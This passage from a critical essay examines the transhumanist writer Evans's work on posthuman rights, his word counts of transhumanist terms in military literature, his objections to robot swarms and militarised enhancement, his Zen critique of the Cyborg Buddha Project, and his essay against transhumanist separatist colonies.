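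If people treat such systems as persons, they may sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice, but if they don't, they may do the systems terrible wrongs. A fire crew that could save either one child or two such robots would have to guess. Evans's rule about "merely machines" could not help, because the crew would first have to know whether the robots were merely machines.

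### Reception and the current dispute

Evans's article seems to have played little part in this debate. Harris and Anthis searched five databases in 2020 and found 294 works on the moral consideration of artificial entities, but his is not among them or in the summaries that the Sentience Institute published with the review. The omission is little evidence of the article's quality, because Harris and Anthis searched for phrases such as "robot rights", not for posthumans, and left out works that mention the subject only briefly.

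Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, found that researchers in this field often seemed unaware of one another's work. Evans, for example, cites Haraway and Latour but not Coeckelbergh, who had published a social-relational case for moral consideration of robots in 2010, or Gunkel, whose book *The Machine Question* appeared in 2012. Both had closely examined whether social engagement can give a machine moral standing, the question Evans's paragraph about machines depends on.

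Scholars and companies still disagreed about the moral status of AI in 2025 and 2026. Seval (2026), in *John-Stewart Gordon (2026) The Robot Rights Manifesto*, reviews a book in which the philosopher John-Stewart Gordon builds towards a strong claim about robot rights. Gordon had argued in 2020 that a robot's moral status is not "a matter of popular vote or social opinion". *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, by Birhane and two colleagues (2024), argues that machines are not the kind of thing that can have rights, and that talk of robot rights may shield companies from accountability for harm to people. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let some of them end persistently abusive conversations, while saying that it remained highly uncertain about their moral status. The same month Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, published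 an essay that called work on model welfare premature and dangerous. He worried mostly about the effects on people who engage with AI as someone, and feared that people would come to believe so strongly in conscious AI that they would campaign for its rights and even its citizenship.

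## What Evans rejects in transhumanism: war, transcendence and separation

Evans is sympathetic to transhumanism, but he objects to armies that adopt its technology, to transhumanists who claim that Buddhism supports their views, and to enthusiasts who want to found their own societies. He wrote his papers on the military first, beginning with a word count.

### Counting words in military journals

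For *Singularity Warfare*, Evans searched the Military & Government Collection, a database with the full text of nearly 300 journals and magazines. He looked for five terms from the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ and got 5,190 hits. "Posthuman" and "transhuman" got only 14 of these, and ten of those were reviews of two books, Francis Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future* and Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*. Evans concluded that military thinkers and policy makers were ignorant of transhumanism.

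In *Singularity Terrorism* (August 2013), Evans reported that he had searched the same database again. The two words now had 15 hits ("hey, it's progress!" he wrote), while hits for the technical terms had multiplied.

| Search term | Hits in the 2007 paper | Hits in the 2013 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2,563 | 4,655 |
| Biotechnology | 1,662 | 7,009 |
| Nanotechnology | 951 | 2,070 |
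| Posthuman and transhuman | 14 | 15 |

This time he withdrew the charge of ignorance. On public US military websites he found "augmented reality" nearly 1,900 times, but "transhuman" and its variants fewer than 100 times. "Posthuman" had fewer than 30 hits after he discarded pages about "off-post humans". Evans argued that technologies such as augmented reality had a "transhuman provenance" because they grew out of the same science fiction as transhumanism. One of his examples is Eyekon, a system designed to identify friends and enemies in soldiers' weapon sights and draw their attention to the most desirable target. He thought that an army that pays for such technologies is not ignorant of transhumanist concerns just because it seldom uses the word "transhuman".

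Evans returned to the question in *Transhumanism (dot) Mil* with a longer list of terms. He ran the titles of all 207 articles in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* through two word-counting programs and found 298 words that occurred at least twice. After removing names, dates and common words and merging similar terms, he had 65. His own two articles with "singularity" in their titles were enough to put that word on the list. A search for any of the 65 terms returned 1,665,504 hits in the military database but only 112 on websites in the US military's .mil domain. Because the list contained words as general as "philosophy", Evans decided that "transhumanism" by itself was the best indicator. It appeared 20 times as a keyword in the database, ten times as a subject heading and eight times on .mil sites. He concluded that the 2007 finding still held.

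Evans was right to withdraw his charge that military thinkers were ignorant of transhumanism, because people can know an idea without using its name. In a 2002 speech quoted in *Swarms Are Hell*, Tony Tether, then head of the US military research agency DARPA, asked his audience to picture a fighter who would think like a human being but have "the immortality of a machine". The passage describes a transhumanist idea without using transhumanist vocabulary, and Tether gave the speech five years before Evans made the charge.

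Evans could reply that he was looking for the movement's values, not its technology. He had complained in 2007 that the military cared about the technology and not the philosophy. But the values he has in mind, such as personal choice and general well-being, have older names, so an officer could write about whether soldiers may refuse an experimental drug without using the word "transhumanism".

Evans also never says how many articles the database held, so nobody can turn 14 or 20 hits into a rate. By 2013 the database had grown to 416 titles and 288 other sources, such as speeches and reports, and it had six more years of issues, so most words would have had more hits. Readers can only compare the terms with one another. "Posthuman" and "transhuman" accounted for about one hit in 370 in the first search and one in 920 in the second, which suggests that the technologies were spreading much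 faster than the vocabulary.

The database is also not purely military. The ten articles with "transhumanism" as a subject heading came from an engineers' association, *Bloomberg Business*, and magazines such as *Time* and the *New Yorker*. So none came from military journals proper, which supports Evans's conclusion better than the ten he reported.

The count of 112 hits on .mil sites is almost certainly too low. The 65 search terms include "war", "health", "medical" and "history", and the armed forces run hospitals and museums. Six years earlier, "augmented reality" alone had produced about seventeen times as many hits. Google's search form accepted only 32 terms, so Evans split the list into three searches and added up the results. Google may have looked for pages containing all the terms in each search instead of any of them. Evans does not comment on the figure, but he cites it in his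 conclusion.

He also writes that "transhumanism" was among the five terms he searched for in 2007. The term was actually "transhuman", and he searched for that exact word without its longer forms, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the best indicator of 2019. The article cites neither of his 2013 papers on the military and does not mention that he had qualified the 2007 conclusions. It upholds the milder of those conclusions, that transhumanism has had little influence on military literature. That is probably true, although the evidence is mostly that one word is rare.

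### From reforming the military to opposing war

Evans counted words in 2007 because he hoped that transhumanism would make the military more humane. If America's civilian leaders adopted the movement's humanism along with its technology, Evans wrote, their policy of spreading democracy and capitalism might become more consistent and legitimate. Transhumanism might then "shine light into the shadows" cast by the grim uses of its technologies. He thought transhumanists, strategists and policy makers would have to talk to one another for that to happen, because using the technology would not be enough. If they didn't talk, governments might come to regard transhumanists as terrorists.

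By August 2013 Evans's advice was more tactical. He urged militaries to adopt transhumanism as a "toolkit" for understanding how poor and technologically inferior terrorist groups had become so powerful. Those groups worked in small, quick networks with cheap technology, and armies could copy them while refusing to attack civilians. Apart from that refusal, the paper keeps little of the humanism he had hoped for in 2007.

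Evans took the opposite side in *Swarms Are Hell*, published four months later in the same volume of the journal. He quotes his own sentence about light and shadows as an example of the case for joining technology to warfare. He now says that case includes the belief that overwhelming force can secure military and then political superiority, which reminds him of the American neoconservatives whose strategy had failed badly in Iraq. He doesn't explain what changed his mind. He argues that transhumanism has moral content, so an army does not become transhumanist by buying the devices.

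Transhumanists hold that individuals have a right to modify themselves, but Evans argues that this does not imply that an army has a right to modify its soldiers. Militaries, he writes, "need no consent" from either their own personnel or their victims. He cites the scholar Michael Spezio on attempts to "Vulcanize" soldiers by making them emotionless so that they fight more efficiently.

This is a good objection to compulsory enhancement. It applies less clearly to a volunteer who asks for an implant, and armies can ask for consent, as they do for some medical treatment. But it is hard for a soldier to refuse a commanding officer, so Evans could still say that consent within an army is seldom free enough to satisfy a transhumanist.

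His argument about robot swarms relies on a description by P. W. Singer, a writer on military technology. Each robot would follow simple rules, spread out in an almost random search and broadcast the position of any enemy it found. The others would then gather and attack. No human would control the swarm centrally, so decisions about whom to kill would pass to machines. Evans says this might be acceptable if robots fought only robots. But he expects only the great powers to have such robots, and the people the robots hunt would lose the chance of mercy that a human soldier might show to a mother protecting her children.

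Evans sees a slim hope that some form of ethics could emerge from the swarms themselves, citing Coeckelbergh, whose work on the moral standing of robots he left out of the rights article two years later. Otherwise he is certain that the suffering of civilians cannot be a concern in programming robots for war. That claim is too strong, because a programmer can forbid a robot to fire near a school, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might keep the laws of war more reliably than frightened or vengeful soldiers. The point about mercy is harder to answer, because a robot that followed every rule would still never spare a lawful target out of pity.

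Evans also argues that nuclear and chemical weapons kill indiscriminately and cannot promote the liberty or well-being of the non-combatants they kill. He recalls that the United States helped Saddam Hussein while Iraq was using chemical weapons in the 1980s. His point about non-combatants is plainly true, but it was also true of medieval sieges, and the argument relies only on the humanism that transhumanism shares with many other views.

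Evans accepts that result and goes further, calling all warfare anti-humanist, and therefore anti-transhumanist, "whether sometimes necessary or not". With that phrase he passes over the hard case, where an army is the only thing that can stop a massacre. A humanist who cares about the lives and freedom of the people in danger then has a reason to send it. Evans seems to notice the difficulty when he asks whether the US military wasn't founded to defend a humanist experiment, but he never weighs the people a war might save against those it would kill.

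Evans concludes that militarised transhumanism is "a folly or worse" unless humanism informs the ethics of future warfare. He had a similar hope in 2007, but then he wanted humanism to give American policy more legitimacy, and now he treats it as a standard that American conduct has failed to meet. He wants ethics, diplomacy and politics to restrain war until it is no longer needed.

### Zen and the Cyborg Buddha

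In 2014 Evans criticised the Cyborg Buddha Project of the IEET, the institute that published his papers. Transfigurism's *Cyborg Buddha Project* (2007), a notice on a Mormon transhumanist website, had reported the project's launch. The IEET wanted to discuss how neuroscience and new neurotechnologies would affect happiness, spirituality and meditation. The three directors were James Hughes, a former Buddhist monk, Michael LaTorra, a Zen priest, and George Dvorsky, a practising Buddhist. According to *Cyborg Buddha*, an interview in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, Hughes expected neurotechnologies, including "smart" drugs, to change people's lives most.

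Evans objects to the way transhumanists such as Dvorsky and LaTorra talk about meditation. Dvorsky had compared it to a software enhancement, and LaTorra wanted to develop techniques for "inducing spiritual experiences at will". For the transhumanist, Evans says, meditation is "just another bit of kit". Zazen, or seated meditation, is the core of Zen practice, and it is not a means to anything. The teacher Taisen Deshimaru called it purposeless, and Dogen, who brought the Soto school of Zen to Japan in the thirteenth century, wrote of a practice that "does not seek to make a buddha". The student attends to breath and posture and lets distractions come and go. So far as zazen has an aim, it is to be fully human rather than to become something more.

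Evans finds Christianity a better match for transhumanism than Buddhism. Christians expect the world as we know it to end, and many transhumanists expect a Singularity, a point at which technology transforms life beyond recognition. He describes transhumanism as a kind of *theosis*, or union with God, "through materials and tools". A year later he applied the same word to the woman with the stigma. Zen, by contrast, is about the present moment. He concludes that neither Buddhism nor transhumanism is a form of the other.

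This argument works well against the claim that Zen meditation is a technique for upgrading the mind. Someone who sits for half an hour a day to become cleverer is not doing what Dogen described. But a person can meditate without a purpose and still pursue goals in the rest of life. Jundo, the Zen priest who founded the online community Treeleaf, made this objection in March 2021, when a member asked for his opinion of Evans's paper. In *Zen and Transhumanism*, he agreed that nobody should use zazen as a tool. But after sitting, he wrote, "we can get up" and discover a medicine or work on a social problem. On this view, zazen gives a Buddhist no more reason to refuse a brain implant than to refuse penicillin.

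Jundo would allow many changes to people. He foresees implants and drugs that remove the urge to commit violence, and changes to human DNA that would make people a little more like bonobos and less like chimpanzees. He also thinks people will be able to experience emptiness more easily "at the push of a button", though they would still have to work the insight into their lives over time. Evans fairly objects that a person who presses the button is trying to attain something, when part of what it is supposed to deliver is the satisfaction of not trying to attain anything.

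Evans's argument is weaker when he extends it from Zen to Buddhism as a whole. Most of his examples come from Zen, and he concedes that Pure Land Buddhism, whose followers hope to be reborn in a buddha's paradise, resembles transhumanism in looking forward to a great transformation. There are other exceptions in the Mahayana, the broad tradition that includes Zen, which Tormen (2023) draws on in *Buddhism Has Always Been Posthuman*. In Mahayana literature, bodhisattvas, who seek to free all beings from suffering, can learn to fly, walk through walls and produce several bodies at once. Tibetan commentators treat these powers as important steps on the path. Tibetan Buddhists also clearly treat spiritual practice as a tool when they present tantra as a risky shortcut that can bring enlightenment in one lifetime instead of three immeasurable ages.

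Tormen also records Buddhist views from outside Zen that support Evans. Several early Pali texts describe special powers as incidental or even harmful, and some Buddhists think people should overcome their aversion to illness and ageing rather than illness and ageing themselves. But Buddhists disagree about enhancement, and no argument from zazen can settle the matter for all of them.

Borrmann (2023), in *Reflections on Perspectives of Transhumanism, Buddhist Transhumanism, and Buddhist Modernism*, offers a better route to something like Evans's conclusion, starting from the Buddhist teaching that there is no permanent self. Many transhumanists hope to live on as the same individuals by uploading their minds to a computer, whereas a Buddhist hopes to be free of the delusion of being such an individual. Borrmann adds that somebody whose happiness depended entirely on a working device could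 hardly claim to be liberated. These objections hold for Tibetan Buddhism as well as Zen. Borrmann also contradicts one of Evans's premises by giving Buddhist practice a definite goal, the complete elimination of suffering.

The project's directors don't seem to have answered Evans, but LaTorra's later statements could form the basis of a reply. Transfigurism's *Michael LaTorra explains Buddhist Transhumanism in a nutshell* (2015) quotes him as saying that nothing in the Buddha's teachings forbids science and technology in Buddhist practice. As an analogy, he says that people can protect their feet by wearing shoes or by covering the earth with something soft. Buddhist transhumanists would do both, giving everyone shoes and making large areas safe to walk on barefoot. In an interview with the religion website Patheos, he argues that Buddhism and transhumanism share the aim of reducing suffering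 and increasing happiness.

Such a broad shared aim proves little, because unrelated groups, such as dentists, have it too. But a Buddhist may use technology, since nothing prohibits it, and Evans allows that the two movements "may not be incompatible". The remaining disagreement is about whether Buddhism gives anyone a reason to become posthuman. Because LaTorra is ordained, Evans cannot attribute the transhumanist reading to outsiders who have misunderstood Zen.

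### Colonies for transhumanists

Evans published two essays on the institute's website in 2016, "Cyberspace is the Child of the Industrial Age ..." and *Against Transhuman Separatism*. The second arose from an invitation to a conference on "startup societies", groups of mostly libertarian settlers who want to leave existing states, often for international waters. In it, Evans (2016) admits that such settlements might seem ideal for transhumanist experiments, because no government would stop a settler from altering his body or from entering a civil union with a few humans, a couple of willing cetaceans and "a home-grown artificial intelligence".

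Evans thinks a breakaway transhumanist colony would end badly. A small, isolated group might fall under a leader like David Koresh or Shoko Asahara, whose cults both ended in many deaths. Even a decent colony would harm the movement by making it look like a hobby for eccentrics. Evans has cousins in Smith County, Mississippi, and wants transhumanist ideas to become common there, which is unlikely if people associate implanted chips with "weirdo breakaway folks" on a barge.

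The freedom wouldn't last either. Evans imagines a Mr X who takes so many synthetic hallucinogens that he misses kitchen duty four times in a week. Dirty kitchens spread disease, so the council makes rules, and the rules become laws. In time, Evans says, posthumans would have no more rights there than in New Orleans or Kalamazoo.

That doesn't follow. The story shows that a colony needs some laws, but the council could punish Mr X for the dishes and leave his drugs legal, and nothing in the episode threatens anyone's marriage to a computer. A reader from Fort Galt, one of the projects Evans names, commented under the essay that there should be many different communities, so that the better ones could thrive and the worse ones fail. This answer is reasonable for adults who can move out, but much weaker for a child born in a bad colony or a posthuman whose body needs equipment that only the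 colony can supply.

Evans asks what protection the weak would have in such enclaves. Under his own theory, they would have none unless natural rights also apply on the barge, a question he left open in 2015.

Evans is more generous to machines in the essay than in the 2015 article. He lists "sentient robots" and uplifted termites among the hypothetical posthumans whose rights should concern us, and he summarises the article as concluding that posthumans should have human rights and will also have responsibilities. The word "sentient" suggests that a machine that can feel would be more than "merely" a machine. One adjective in an informal essay cannot settle what he thinks, but this distinction would let him separate the power to make decisions from the standing to hold rights. For example, a swarm of military robots that felt nothing could choose its own targets and still have no rights.
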